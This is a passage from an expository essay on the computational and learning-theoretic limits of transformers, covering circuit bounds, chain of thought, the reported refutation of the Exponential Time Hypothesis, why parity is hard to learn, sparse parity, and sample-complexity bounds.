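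A transformer that writes only a logarithmic number of tokens before answering stays within TC0. Suppose a model reads a million tokens and then writes 20, each either 0 or 1. It has 2²⁰, or about a million, possible chains of thought. A circuit can include a copy of the transformer for every step of every chain, check all the steps at once to find the chain the model would write, and read off its answer. This multiplies the circuit's size by a polynomial factor and adds only a constant to its depth.

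Generating a number of tokens proportional to n makes a transformer much more powerful. It can then compute every function that a Turing machine can compute in linear time, including the cup problem. But it can only solve problems that are solvable in time proportional to n², because each of the new tokens requires attention to a number of earlier positions that is also proportional to n.

Transformers that write a polynomial number of tokens can solve exactly the problems solvable in polynomial time, a class called P. They can solve every problem in P because they can imitate a Turing machine, writing one token per step, and no others because each forward pass takes polynomial time, so a polynomial number of passes does too. P includes graph reachability and most of what people ordinarily use computers for. But a polynomial number of tokens can be impractically large. A method that writes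 n³ tokens for an input of n tokens writes a billion when the input has 1,000.

So once a model can write freely, TC0 limits only what it can work out between one token and the next, not what it can work out overall. Tools and stored notes weaken the limit further. For example, a model that can run Python can pass the list of swaps to a short program.

Some limits remain even then, because they apply to every computer. No program can determine for every other program whether it will stop. And no polynomial-time method can determine, for every position on an n-by-n chessboard, whether White can force a win. Neither proof relies on an unproven conjecture, and the chess result applies to both a single forward pass and a polynomial chain of thought. But such a limit implies little about skill. Chess programs, for example, beat every human on the ordinary board, although they don't work out the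 exact value of most positions.

Models are still limited by how much they can write. According to Kolaitis and Sengupta, Bavandpour and colleagues have calculated minimum chain-of-thought lengths for a range of algorithmic problems. If a developer restricts a model to fewer tokens than the minimum and gives it no tools, the model must fail on some inputs in the formal setting where the bound applies.

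### Limits that rest on conjectures

The result about five cups is conditional on the unproved conjecture that TC0 and NC1 are different. It also relies on two proved facts, that a forward pass fits inside TC0 and that tracking five cups is as hard as any problem in NC1.

Nobody has proved the limit directly, and *Depth Lower Bounds for ReLU Networks with Binary Inputs* (2026) explains why for networks of ReLU units, which output their weighted sum if it is positive and 0 otherwise. Two such units make a threshold gate. If z is the number of ones in the input, ReLU(z − k + 1) − ReLU(z − k) equals 1 when z is at least k and 0 when it is smaller. Networks of these units are therefore at least as powerful as threshold circuits. Proving that polynomial-size ReLU networks of any constant depth cannot compute some explicit yes-or-no function would also prove that the function is outside TC0, and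 finding such a function is a central open problem.

The paper, from June 2026, reports that no strong lower bounds are known even for depth-three threshold circuits. In August, Kolaitis and Sengupta described it as open whether TC0 equals P, so nobody could have separated TC0 from NC1 by then either. Chukhin's November review of circuit lower bounds mentions no such separation. Whether TC0 equals NC1 was therefore apparently still open at the end of November 2026, though AI systems have recently been settling problems in this field so quickly that this could soon change.

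### The fall of the Exponential Time Hypothesis

Another well-known conjecture, about the problem 3-SAT, has recently turned out to be false. 3-SAT is the problem of deciding whether any choice of true or false for n variables satisfies a list of conditions such as "x or y or not z". Trying every choice takes about 2ⁿ steps. The faster methods researchers had found all took about 2ᶜⁿ steps for some constant c. In 1999 Russell Impagliazzo and Ramamohan Paturi proposed the Exponential Time Hypothesis (ETH), that c can never go below some positive limit. A stronger version, SETH, adds that this limit approaches 1 as longer conditions are allowed.

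On 26 October 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic independently released AI-generated proofs that refute both hypotheses. *ETH is Dead, Long Live SH* (Brunner, Demaine and colleagues, 2026) reports that the new algorithms take 2 to the power O(n log log n/√log n) steps, where the O stands for a constant factor. The exponent is n times a quantity that shrinks to zero as n grows, so for every positive c, the algorithms eventually take fewer than 2 to the power cn steps. But the quantity shrinks very slowly. If the constant factor is 1 and logarithms are to base 2, it is still about 0.66 when n is 2¹⁰⁰.

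A theorem that assumes ETH is still valid, but it no longer gives any reason to believe its conclusion. Several limits on transformers relied on ETH or its stronger form, SETH, and most of them concerned speed. *On The Computational Complexity of Self-Attention* (Duman Keles, Wijewardena and Hegde, 2022) proved that, unless SETH is false, computing attention takes time proportional to the square of the input length, even if an approximate answer is good enough. *Subquadratic Algorithms and Hardness for Attention with Any Temperature* (2025) also gives lower bounds for approximate attention under SETH. *Fundamental Limitations on Subquadratic Alternatives to Transformers* (2024) instead used SETH to limit what faster architectures can compute, showing that those designed to run in less than quadratic time cannot perform certain tasks, such as finding the most similar pair in a large set of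 documents.

Neither the TC0 ceiling nor the conditional limit on tracking cups depends on ETH or SETH. The limit on tracking cups assumes only that TC0 differs from NC1.

Many of the results that did depend on them may still hold on other grounds. Many arguments from SETH rely on the Orthogonal Vectors problem, which asks whether two lists of n bit strings contain a pair, one from each list, with no position where both have a 1. SETH implied that solving this problem takes nearly n² steps. The reverse implication is not known, and Chukhin notes that the conjecture that Orthogonal Vectors takes this long is still open. A proof that used SETH only to get this bound can therefore start from the conjecture instead. *On the Computational Hardness of Transformers* (2026) already does this with a three-list version, and obtains a lower bound for whole transformers that matches the running time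 of the obvious algorithm. Chukhin also proved, without any conjecture, that constant-depth circuits of AND, OR and NOT gates need nearly n² gates to solve the two-list problem when the strings are long enough.

Brunner and colleagues make a similar repair for ETH by returning to the Satisfiability Hypothesis, which Richard Stearns and Harry Hunt proposed in 1990. It rules out only algorithms that take 2^(L^(1−ε)) steps on formulas of length L, for any constant ε above zero. The new algorithms are too slow to refute it, and many old lower bounds follow from it with slightly smaller exponents.

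The episode is a reason to be less confident in similar conjectures. The main evidence for ETH was that many capable people had searched for decades without finding a faster algorithm, and the evidence that TC0 differs from NC1 is largely of the same kind. Within a few weeks of October, a long-standing conjecture about finding three numbers that sum to zero was also disproved. However, ETH was a much stronger claim than most conjectures in the field. Aaronson (2026), in *I’ve been drinking wine in my kitchen*, wrote that the refutation of ETH had lowered his confidence that P ≠ NP from 97% to 95%. He raised it to 96% after AI systems proved an algebraic analogue of P ≠ NP in November. It seems reasonable to treat the separation of TC0 from NC1 as also probably true but not certain.

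The refutation is also an existence result with no practical effect so far. The day after the announcement, Szeider, in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH*, used the paper's own parameters to calculate how large an input must be before OpenAI's method does anything except try every possibility. The algorithm in the main text needs an input with 2 to the power 10¹⁰ variables. The algorithm in an appendix, which achieves the main theorem's bound, is exhaustive search on every input with fewer than 2¹³¹⁰⁷¹ variables and clauses (the conditions), a number with 39,457 digits. No computer has enough memory to hold an input on which either algorithm improves on exhaustive search.

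Anthropic's algorithm is no more usable. For formulas with as many clauses as variables, the published version overtakes the best earlier methods for counting solutions at about 2³³⁸⁵⁸ clauses (Majdoddin, 2026, *Lowered crossover points of Anthropic's subexponential 3-SAT algorithm*). Majdoddin lowered this to about 2⁴²⁰ within days, which shows that a first construction can be far from the best possible, but 2⁴²⁰ is still more than the number of atoms in the observable universe. For 3-SAT in general, he also proved that a broad class of algorithms built in the same way offers no advantage below about 2⁶⁰⁰⁰ variables, though OpenAI's algorithm is outside that class.

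The same could happen with TC0 and NC1. If someone proved them equal, sufficiently wide transformers could track five cups through lists of any length in a single forward pass. The conditional limit would be gone, but if the construction needed networks on the scale of Szeider's thresholds, no model that anyone could build would follow the cups any better.

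## Can training find what a network can represent?

Parity is the task of deciding whether a string has an odd number of ones. Researchers have written down transformer weights that solve it, but when transformers have to answer immediately, ordinary training doesn't find weights that work on long strings. Because the task is so simple, theorists have worked out much of the reason.

### A transformer that computes parity

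The early paper *Theoretical Limitations of Self-Attention in Neural Sequence Models* (2019) proved that no transformer with hard attention can compute parity at every length, which made training look irrelevant. If a small fraction of the input symbols are fixed in the right way, the network attends to them and ignores almost all the others, but parity depends on every symbol.

The proof does not apply to softmax attention. *Overcoming a Theoretical Limitation of Self-Attention* (Chiang and Cholak, 2022) describes a two-layer softmax transformer that computes parity for strings of any length. The transformer counts the ones, then checks whether the position with that number is odd or even.

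1. An attention head gives all n positions equal weight, so it outputs the average number of ones, k/n, where k is the number of ones.
2. At each position i, a small feed-forward network compares i with k. It outputs 1/n at the position where i = k and 0 everywhere else.
3. Two heads in the second layer read these outputs. One favours odd positions and the other favours even positions, and the network subtracts the second result from the first. The difference is positive if k is odd and negative if k is even.

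For example, 10110 contains three ones, so only position 3 has an output above zero after step 2. The head that gives more weight to odd positions receives more of that output, so the answer is "odd".

Chiang and Cholak ran this network on strings of up to 1,000 bits, and it made no mistakes. But with the strength of the second layer's attention set to 1, it gives the right answer for a string of 999 bits a probability of only about 50.00004%. Layer normalization, a standard operation that rescales each vector to a fixed size, can magnify the difference as much as one likes. For this to work at every length, programmers have to leave out the small constant they normally add to avoid dividing by zero.

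Chiang and Cholak then trained transformers with the same number of layers and heads and the same position codes, starting from random weights. None learned parity, whatever settings they tried. The weight that scales the count of ones in the hand-built network shows why its solution is hard to find. The correct value is 1. At 1.002, a string with 500 ones produces a count of 501, and the answer is wrong. When Chiang and Cholak varied this weight, the loss rose and fell so rapidly that gradient descent would struggle to recover from even a small error.

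*Parity, Sensitivity, and Transformers* (Kozachinskiy, Steifer and Wałęga, 2026) constructs a four-layer transformer that computes parity without the earlier network's unusual features, such as a position code that depends on the length of the whole string. It uses softmax attention and needs no layer normalization. But its position codes include the tenth power of the position, which is already 10³⁰ at position 1,000, so the network is still unlike anything that training produces. The paper also proves that a single layer can never compute parity.

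### Why sensitive functions are hard for transformers

The sensitivity of a function at a string is the number of bits that would each change the answer if flipped alone. Its average sensitivity is the mean over all strings of the same length. Flipping any bit changes a string's parity, so parity's average sensitivity on strings of n bits is n, the highest possible value. Kozachinskiy and colleagues' proof about single layers relies on average sensitivity, which can grow only about as fast as √n for a one-layer transformer.

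Kövér, Butoi and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding the Parameter Space Geometry of Transformers Encoding Boolean Functions*, trained transformers on several functions of 100 bits, with 10,000 example strings for each. The table compares three of these functions.

| Function | Average sensitivity | Result of training |
|---|---|---|
| Parity | 100 | not learned |
| Majority: are more than half the bits ones? | about 8 | learned perfectly |
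| First: is the first bit a one? | 1 | learned perfectly |

In *Why are Sensitive Functions Hard for Transformers?*, Hahn and Rofin (2024) connect sensitivity to training. One token among n has little influence on the output of softmax attention, so the network must amplify small differences, through large weights or layer normalization, for a single flipped bit to change the answer. They prove that, if the weights stay the same size, the square of the amplification that parity requires from layer normalization grows roughly in proportion to √n. This is a problem for training because a network that amplifies small differences in its input also amplifies small errors in its weights.

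Their main theorem makes this precise. Take a transformer that answers +1 or −1, shift all its weights by a small random amount, and measure the average squared change in its output. However small the shift, on sufficiently long strings this change is at least about

average sensitivity / n

minus a term that shrinks exponentially as the network gets wider. For First, the ratio tends to zero, so the theorem predicts no problem. For parity, it is 1, which is the change one would see if the shifted network always output 0, halfway between the two answers. The weights that compute parity therefore lie at isolated points, at the bottom of steep and narrow dips in the loss. This also explains the poor length generalization on parity, since any slight error in the weights eventually ruins the answers as strings get longer.

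Hahn and Rofin's experiments are consistent with the theorem. They trained transformers on strings of 4 to 30 bits, and for parity the dips became steadily steeper as the strings got longer. For Majority, First and a simple average of the bits, the dips were orders of magnitude less steep and hardly changed with length. They also trained transformers on part of a random function of 10 bits and used them to predict the rest. The completed functions were less sensitive than the true ones, so the preference for low sensitivity is not limited to parity.

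But the theorem describes the loss landscape for very long strings and doesn't prove that gradient descent fails at any particular length. At 25 bits, 39 of Hahn and Rofin's runs did learn parity, with the loss suddenly dropping to zero as the weights entered a steep dip. The difficulty is also specific to the architecture, since recurrent networks learn parity easily and generalize to longer strings.

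Kövér and colleagues proved in June 2026 that a transformer with randomly drawn weights has, with probability 1, at least N to the power (D − 1)/(2L) − 5 strings of every sufficiently large length N on which flipping any single bit leaves the network's answer unchanged. Here D is the network's width and L its number of layers, and the theorem allows layer normalization without the small constant. Parity has no such strings, because flipping any bit changes it. The weights that compute parity at all lengths therefore have zero volume, just as a line has zero area, and a random starting point almost surely misses them.

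Training may still find them, just as a marble rolls towards the lowest point of a bowl even though that point has zero area. Kövér and colleagues point out that Bayesian learning can never reach a set of weights that had zero probability at the start, but they acknowledge that training is not exactly Bayesian. Their theorem also rules out First, which their networks learned perfectly at 100 bits, but the theorem applies only at much greater lengths. For a model with the dimensions of LLaMA 7B (width 4,096 and 32 layers), the formula guarantees about N⁵⁹ insensitive strings of length N, which is more than the total number of strings of that length until N reaches about 535.

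### Barriers for whole classes of functions

Other hardness results do not depend on the details of transformers. Avrim Blum and Ronald Rivest proved in *Training a 3-Node Neural Network is NP-Complete* (1988) that training can be hard even for a network with two hidden units and one output unit. The problem is to decide whether any weights make this network fit a given list of examples. Unless P = NP, no polynomial-time method can decide this for every list.

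The problem is hard partly because the network is limited to three units. Developers use networks with far more weights than they need to fit their examples, which often makes fitting easy. The LessWrong post *Deep learning as program synthesis* describes a 2017 experiment in which Zhang and colleagues trained a standard image classifier on pictures with random labels. The network memorized almost all of the labels, but this didn't help it classify new pictures. For large networks, then, the harder problem is to find weights that also work on new inputs.

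Cryptography shows that it can be impossible in practice for training to find a function that a network can represent. In *Cryptographic Limitations on Learning Boolean Formulae and Finite Automata* (1989), Michael Kearns and Leslie Valiant used public-key ciphers, in which anyone can encrypt a message but only the holder of a private key can decrypt it. An attacker can produce unlimited training data by encrypting random bits and recording which bit each ciphertext hides. A learning method that could use these examples to predict the bits in new ciphertexts would break the cipher. But a small circuit with the private key built in can decrypt them.

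Kearns and Valiant showed that, if problems such as factoring large numbers are hard, threshold circuits of constant depth, which define TC0, can compute functions that no efficient method can learn from examples alone. A transformer can represent some of these functions in a single forward pass. *Deep learning as program synthesis* gives another example in its comments, where its author points to pseudorandom functions, whose outputs look random to every efficient test. A programmer can write one directly into a network's weights, but training can't find it in polynomial time, because a successful training run would itself be an efficient test that distinguishes the outputs from random ones.

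These proofs assume that certain ciphers are hard to break. In 1994 Peter Shor found a method that would factor large numbers efficiently on a sufficiently large quantum computer, so a hardness proof based on factoring does not apply to learning methods that run on such a machine. The newer US post-quantum standards, which are designed to resist quantum attacks, rely largely on problems about lattices, which are regular grids of points in many dimensions. Adam Klivans and Alexander Sherstov derived similar hardness results from lattice problems in 2006.

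Abbe, Bengio and colleagues propose a barrier closer to ordinary reasoning in *How Far Can Transformers Reason?* (2024). They define a task's globality as the smallest number of tokens that, together with how often each token occurs, let one predict the answer better than chance. They conjecture that ordinary training from random weights is efficient only if this number stays constant as the input grows. In one of their examples, the input is a list of connections that form either one large loop or two smaller ones. The task is to determine whether two marked points are on the same loop, and no short stretch of a loop gives any hint of the answer.

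The conjecture fits their experiments, but nobody has proved it. It also doesn't account for parity. The number of ones in a string determines its parity, and the definition of globality takes that number as given, so parity has a globality of zero. Sensitivity and globality therefore identify different tasks as hard to learn, and neither fully accounts for what transformers fail to learn.

The NP-hardness and cryptographic results are also limited as forecasts because they concern the worst member of a class. They show that every efficient method fails on some function in the class, but different methods may fail on different functions. They don't show that any particular function is hard to learn, since a trivial "learner" could output a function chosen in advance without looking at any data.

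Unlike a cipher, the task of finding flaws in software was not designed to defeat learning methods. People learn to do it, although they start with what evolution gave them and learn from explanations as well as examples. A barrier that stops every efficient learner would stop people too, which is also a problem for the argument by van Rooij and colleagues that human-like AI is intractable to learn. Gradient descent may still fail to learn the task. To find out, one has to study the particular task and training method, because the hardness of the task's wider class is little help.

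### Gradient descent is universal too

In *On the Universality of Deep Learning* (2020), Emmanuel Abbe and Colin Sandon proved that if an efficient algorithm can learn something from examples, some neural network of polynomial size can learn it too when trained with stochastic gradient descent, which updates the weights after each example or small batch. The network's starting weights already contain the learning algorithm. They arrange the connections so that updates write information about the examples into some of the weights, as a computer writes to memory, while the rest of the network runs the algorithm.

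In a harder version of parity, the answer is the parity of some unknown subset of 100 bits. Any wrong guess about the subset gives the right answer on exactly half of all strings, whether it is wrong about one bit or fifty. A gradient averaged over many strings therefore contains almost no useful information about which guesses are closer. But each example is also a linear equation about which bits belong to the subset, and Gaussian elimination, the schoolbook method for simultaneous equations, solves the system quickly. Abbe and Sandon's construction can carry out such a method even with some noise in the gradients, but they also prove that it loses this ability if each update averages over a large enough batch.

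This is a universality proof about learning rather than representation, and it has the same weakness as the proofs about Turing machines. Setting the starting weights requires already having the learning algorithm, and the theorem gives no reason to think that a network with ordinary random weights will behave like this one. But it does limit proofs of hardness. If some efficient method can learn a task, nobody can prove that gradient descent fails on it for all networks. A proof of hardness for such a task has to specify the architecture, the starting weights, the batch size or some other part of the training recipe, and it applies only while developers keep to that part.

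For more ordinary networks, Malach, Yehudai and colleagues prove in *The Connection Between Approximation, Depth Separation and Learnability in Neural Networks* (2021) that gradient descent can teach a deep network a function only if some shallow network can approximate it at least weakly. Weak approximation means doing a little better than a trivial guess. Intuitively, if no simple network can do that, the first gradients give training no direction. Some functions that deep networks represent efficiently are therefore out of reach for training, because shallow networks cannot approximate them even weakly. This means we can sometimes use proofs about the limits of shallow networks to learn what training can teach deep ones. The condition is necessary but not sufficient, since a shallow network with one hidden unit per bit can compute parity exactly, and transformers still fail to learn it.

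Predictions of hardness can also fail because a network represents the data in an unexpected way. In the path-star task, many separate paths of equal length lead from one root, and the model has to write out the path from the root to a given endpoint. The first step is the hard one because finding it means tracing the whole path backwards. Earlier work showed that transformers fail at this even on tiny graphs when the prompt lists the connections. *Language Models, Graph Searching, and Supervision Adulteration* (2025) mentions a link between this task and parity.

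In *Deep sequence models tend to memorize geometrically; it is unclear why*, Noroozizadeh, Nagarajan and colleagues (2026) had the model memorize one fixed graph in its weights instead. They expected the computation needed to learn the first step to grow exponentially with path length, since every wrong combination of backward steps looks equally bad. Yet after training on the first step for 75% of the paths, models predicted the first step of unseen paths with up to 100% accuracy, on graphs of up to 50,000 points with paths 6 to 10 steps long.

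The models succeeded because, while memorizing single connections, they had moved the vectors for points on the same path close together. They could then find the first step by picking the nearest candidate. When Noroozizadeh and colleagues froze the vectors at random values, the models failed. The task is artificial, and the researchers' expectation was an intuition rather than a theorem. Still, their reasoning was sound for one way of storing the graph, and the models learned a different one.

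### Training on the steps

Including a chain of thought in the training data makes the largest difference. A transformer can then compute parity by writing the running parity after each bit. For 1011, the running parities are 1, 1, 0 and 1. Each depends only on the previous one and the next bit, so a table with four rows covers every case. Hahn and Rofin prove that the sensitivity of each step stays below a constant however long the string is. When they trained transformers this way, the dips in the loss remained shallow even at a length of about 300.

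Training on steps also solves the version with an unknown subset. Suppose the subset consists of bits 1, 2 and 4 out of five. For the string 11111, the final answer is 1, which reveals little about the subset. The running parities are 1, 0, 0, 1 and 1. Starting from 0, they change at bits 1, 2 and 4, so this one example shows the whole subset.

*Sub-Task Decomposition Enables Learning in Sequence to Sequence Tasks* (Wies, Levine and Shashua, 2022) proves that the parity of an unknown subset, which gradient-based training cannot learn efficiently from final answers, becomes learnable when the training data include the intermediate results. The theorem extends to any task that splits into a polynomial number of simple steps, each depending on only a few earlier results. A commenter on *Deep learning as program synthesis* recalls a similar result from an experiment in which a network had to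 judge the angle of a line in each of several images and report the parity of the results. When trained only on the final answer, the network stopped learning at about four images, but with targets for the individual images it could handle up to 20.

*Auto-Regressive Next-Token Predictors are Universal Learners* (Eran Malach, 2023) shows that even linear next-token predictors can learn any function that a Turing machine computes efficiently, if their training examples contain suitable chains of thought. *A Theory of Learning with Autoregressive Chain of Thought* (Joshi, Vardi and colleagues, 2025) compares learning from complete chains with learning from only questions and final answers. It studies models that apply a rule repeatedly, adding one token each time, with the last token as the answer. For some simple rules, learning from questions and final answers alone is computationally hard,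 while learning from complete chains is easy. The paper also constructs a class of rules that can represent any computation and can be learned efficiently from complete chains.

These results are more relevant to forecasting than the universality proofs about fixed weights, because they include a training method. They still assume that someone can supply the intermediate steps as training data. This is trivial for parity, but such data may not exist for a task that nobody knows how to break down.

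Reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for good answers, reduces how many worked examples people have to provide. In *How Reinforcement Learning After Next-Token Prediction Facilitates Learning*, Tsilivis, Malach and colleagues (2025) trained transformers on parity, using many examples that gave only the answer and a few that also showed the steps. After next-token training alone, the transformers generalized only with extreme amounts of data or computation. When reinforcement learning followed, they learned the task, and their responses became longer.

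Suppose a trained model writes out the steps in one response out of ten and is then always right, while in the other nine it guesses and is right half the time. If each round of training imitates only the correct responses, the odds of writing the steps double every round, starting with a rise from 1:9 to 2:9. The share of responses with steps rises from 10% to 18% after one round and to 88% after six. In a simplified model, Tsilivis and colleagues prove that learning is efficient as long as the share of worked examples is not exponentially small in the number of bits. If it is, the model almost never writes steps that could earn a reward.

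In February 2022, Chiang and Cholak reported that transformers could not learn parity. Later that year, Anil and colleagues found that transformers learn it well if they write out intermediate steps. Both findings are correct, but a forecast based only on the first would have failed within months. A failure under one training method is therefore weak evidence that AI systems will continue to lack an ability. It is stronger evidence when developers have no practical way to supply the intermediate steps, and when models succeed too rarely to learn from rewards.

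## How much data and computation does learning take?

Even when training can find the right weights, it may need more examples or more computer time than anyone can supply. Some tasks need very few examples but an enormous amount of computation.

### Counting the candidates

The simplest limit on the number of examples applies to any learner that picks a function from a finite class H and gets all its training examples right. For a network, H is its expressivity. Let e be the error rate we can accept on new examples, and d the acceptable risk of ending up with a worse function. If |H| is the number of functions in the class, then

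(ln|H| + ln(1/d)) / e

examples are enough. Schapire and Xi (2008), in *COS 511*, a set of lecture notes, prove this in a few steps.

1. Call a function bad if it is wrong on more than a fraction e of inputs. A bad function gets a random example right with a probability below 1 − e.
2. It gets m independent examples right with a probability below (1 − e)ᵐ, which is at most exp(−em).
3. H contains at most |H| bad functions, so the probability that any of them fits all m examples is at most |H| × exp(−em).
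4. Setting this equal to d and solving for m gives the formula.

A network with a billion 16-bit weights has 2 to the power 16 billion possible settings, so ln|H| is at most about 11 billion. For 1% error and 99% confidence, the formula gives about 1.1 trillion examples. For a rule with only two 16-bit weights, such as whether a point lies above a line, it gives about 2,700 examples.

Greater expressivity weakens this guarantee, because every extra function is another candidate that might fit the examples by luck. The formula gives 73 million examples for the lookup table for 20-bit strings, which has only about a million rows. A table that guesses on its empty rows reaches 1% error after about 4 million random examples. Schapire and Xi call the bound "very loose" and value it for the general relation it captures.

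The formula is even looser for real networks. The random-label experiment mentioned earlier comes from *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization* (Zhang, Bengio and colleagues, 2016). One of the networks that memorized random labels had 1.65 million weights and was trained on 50,000 pictures in ten categories. When trained the same way on the true labels, it classified 86% of new pictures correctly. Even at 16 bits per weight, the formula gives about 130 million examples for a 14% error rate, over 2,000 times as many as the network had. The class H is the same in both cases, so its size cannot explain why the network generalized from the true labels but not from the random ones.

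The bound is loose because it treats all functions alike and has to hold even if the learner picks the worst function that fits the examples. Wilson (2025), in *Deep Learning is Not So Mysterious or Different*, argues that decades-old theory already solves this problem. If each function h is given a prior probability P(h) before any data is seen, ln(1/P(h)) replaces ln|H| in the bound. With a prior that favours functions with short descriptions, ln(1/P(h)) is roughly 0.69 times the number of bits in the compressed network. If the billion-weight network fitted its examples and compressed to one megabyte, about 550 million examples would be enough instead of 1.1 trillion. Adding complicated functions to the class then does little harm if the learner favours simple ones. In Wilson's curve-fitting examples, a polynomial of degree 15, with a penalty that grows for higher powers, did at least as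 well as a polynomial of degree 2 on every problem and amount of data he tried.

But the compressed size is only known after training, so although the improved bound can certify a finished network, forecasters can't use it to predict how much data a new ability will take.

Language models raise another difficulty because neighbouring tokens are not independent examples. Whole documents are closer to independent, but models have hundreds of times more weights than documents. *Compute-Optimal LLMs Provably Generalize Better With Scale* (Finzi, Kapoor and colleagues, 2025) therefore bounds the error on each token given the text before it. The models it covers are trained on about 20 tokens per weight, roughly the ratio that gives the lowest loss for a fixed amount of computation. Typically, the model gives the correct next token a probability of about 13% on its training text (a geometric average).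 The theorem guarantees about 2% on new text for a slightly compressed version of the model, while guessing among 50,000 tokens would give 0.002%. The guarantee improves as models grow, partly because compression worsens the predictions of larger models less. Theory can now account for some of the generalization of language models, but only for their average success at predicting text.

### Sparse parity: few examples, many steps

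Learning the parity of an unknown subset of n bits is the clearest case of a problem that needs little data but a lot of computation. It is called sparse parity when only k of the n bits count. With n = 50 and k = 10, there are about 10 billion candidate subsets, so identifying the right one takes about 33 bits of information. Each example supplies at most one bit, and it eliminates about half of the remaining wrong candidates because a wrong subset predicts the label correctly half the time. After 40 examples, the chance that any wrong candidate remains is below 1%.

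Finding the parity that fits is much harder for gradient descent. Theorists model it as a learner that receives only averages over examples, each with some error t. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) explains that one average can test only about 1/t² parities. With an error of 0.01, that is 10,000 parities at a time, so testing 10 billion takes about a million averages. Greater precision reduces the number of averages needed, but each average then requires more examples.

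Known gradient methods need a number of steps that grows roughly as n^k. When k is 10 and n doubles from 50 to 100, the information required rises only from 33 to 44 bits, but the number of steps rises about a thousandfold. Gaussian elimination avoids this growth, but it fails if the answers contain even a little noise. Researchers believe that with such noise, every method needs a number of steps that grows as n raised to some multiple of k.

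Barak, Edelman and colleagues (*Hidden Progress in Deep Learning*, 2022) tested how close ordinary training comes to this limit. They trained 15 kinds of small network on strings of 10, 20 or 30 bits, of which two, three or four were relevant. With a suitable learning rate, each kind learned every version of the task within 100,000 steps in at least a fifth of the attempts. Small transformers also succeeded, but less reliably. In almost all cases, accuracy stayed near chance for a long time and then rose suddenly.

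Barak and colleagues found that the gradient contains a faint trace of the answer from the start. The networks were not searching at random, because a random search sometimes succeeds early and none of a million trials did. In the case they analysed, with k relevant bits out of n, the gradient differs between relevant and irrelevant bits by an amount of order n^(−(k−1)/2). Detecting this difference takes about n^(k−1) examples, ignoring constants, which is 125,000 for four relevant bits out of 50 and 2 million billion for ten. Training gradually amplifies the difference, and this steady progress can be measured by how far the weights have moved, even while accuracy is still flat.

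A flat accuracy curve is therefore weak evidence that a model is learning nothing. Changes in the weights can show that an ability is developing, but not which ability it is or how useful it will be.

### Trading one resource for another

Edelman, Goel and colleagues (2023), in *Pareto Frontiers in Neural Feature Learning*, proved that data, network size, training time and luck can partly replace one another. Ignoring logarithmic factors, gradient training with slightly noisy updates can be sure of learning every sparse parity with probability p only if

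weights × updates × examples > p × (number of candidate subsets) / 2

Wide networks can learn from fewer examples because their units search in parallel. Suppose each unit starts out connected to 10 of 50 bits at random, and four bits are relevant. About one unit in 1,100 will be connected to all four, so a network with many thousands of units will probably contain several. Such a unit has to pick out the relevant bits from only 10, which takes about 10³ = 1,000 examples instead of 50³ = 125,000, again ignoring constants.

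Edelman and colleagues tested how width affects learning in about 200,000 training runs, using networks with 10 to 100,000 units and 100 to a million examples. Wider networks succeeded more often, needed fewer examples and took fewer training steps. From the finite-class bound, one would expect wider networks to need more examples, because they can represent more functions. Width also usually helped on 16 real datasets of the kind found in spreadsheets, though Edelman and colleagues call those tests preliminary. But when Barak and colleagues gave networks an unlimited supply of new examples, extra width eventually stopped making training faster.

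*Representation Complexity Along Learning Trajectories* (Singh, De Llanza and Buckley, 2026) compares the network needed to represent a sparse parity, which is the parity of k out of n input bits, with the network needed to discover it. Once the subset of k bits is known, a number of units proportional to k is enough, regardless of n. To discover the subset, the number of examples times the "effective width" has to be on the order of n^(k−1). Effective width measures how many really different signals the units produce, so a thousand near-copies of one unit count as one. The theory covers only shallow networks, and the experiments went up to only 11 bits. Still, the result shows that finding a compact solution can require many examples or a wide network, so a proof that a small network can have some ability is not evidence that training a small network will produce it.

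Sparse parity is an extreme case, because a learner who has found nine of the ten bits still does no better than chance. Partial progress is useful in most skills. For example, a programmer who can recognize some kinds of software flaw is more useful than one who recognizes none. Training on intermediate steps also removes most of the difficulty, as it does with full parity. Barak and colleagues leave open how often tasks in language and programming contain parts that resemble sparse parity.

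### Representable and learnable from a reasonable number of examples

Ordinary expressivity proofs don't account for the data or computation that learning takes. In *Statistically Meaningful Approximation*, Wei, Chen and Ma (2022) proposed a stricter standard that takes the number of examples into account. Under this standard, a family of networks represents a class of functions with m examples and error e only if a single training objective works for every function in the class. The objective works for a function if the network that best meets it on m random examples labeled by that function has, with 99% probability, an error of at most e on new examples.

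Wei and colleagues proved that transformers meet this standard for Turing machines that stop within T steps. The number of examples needed grows polynomially with the machine's number of states, its number of symbols and the logarithm of T. When T is a billion, its base-2 logarithm is only about 30. Existing bounds for earlier constructions would have grown at least in proportion to T.

The improvement comes from making the network robust to small changes in its weights. Earlier constructions relied on numbers as small as 1/T, which a slight error can wipe out. Wei and colleagues instead write each position in binary and add layers that round every intermediate value to 0 or 1 before errors build up. Their training objective favors networks whose answers don't change when the weights shift slightly.

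Running time matters so little because it doesn't change the number of possible machines. A Turing machine with 100 states and 4 symbols has a rule for each of 400 combinations of state and symbol, and each rule is one of 800 possibilities (a new state, a symbol to write and a direction). That makes 800⁴⁰⁰, or about 10¹¹⁶¹, possible machines. By the finite-class bound, about 270,000 examples are enough for 1% error, however long the machines run. Wei and colleagues show that a transformer can reach a similar kind of guarantee even though it can represent far more than these machines.

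But 270,000 examples are of little use if the learner has to search through 10¹¹⁶¹ machines. The standard assumes that the learner finds the network that best meets the objective, and Wei and colleagues acknowledge that optimizing their objective is computationally intractable. They also proved that ordinary feedforward networks meet the standard for circuits, with a number of examples polynomial in the circuit's size. For the decryption circuits in Kearns and Valiant's proof, the examples therefore contain enough information to identify the function, but no feasible computation can extract that information if the ciphers are secure. The new standard rules out some unrealistic representations, but meeting it is not enough to predict that training will succeed.

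### What broad pretraining changes

All these theorems concern a learner that starts from nothing and learns one task. Developers instead train a language model on text about almost everything, so many tasks share the cost of whatever they have in common. *Beyond the Black Box* describes a bound by Zakerinia and colleagues (2025) that captures this. With n tasks and m examples of each, the gap between average error in training and on new examples is at most

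√((B × ln 2 + ln(1/d)) / 2mn)

where B is the number of bits needed to describe the solutions to all the tasks together.

Suppose that the tasks share 10 million bits of structure and that each needs another 1,000 bits of its own. Guaranteeing a gap of at most 5 percentage points with 99% confidence takes about 1.4 billion examples for a task learned alone. If a model learns a thousand such tasks together, each needs about 1.5 million examples. If the shared structure is already fixed, the model has to learn only the 1,000 bits specific to a new task, which takes about 140,000 examples. These numbers are invented, and the reduction depends on how much structure the tasks share.

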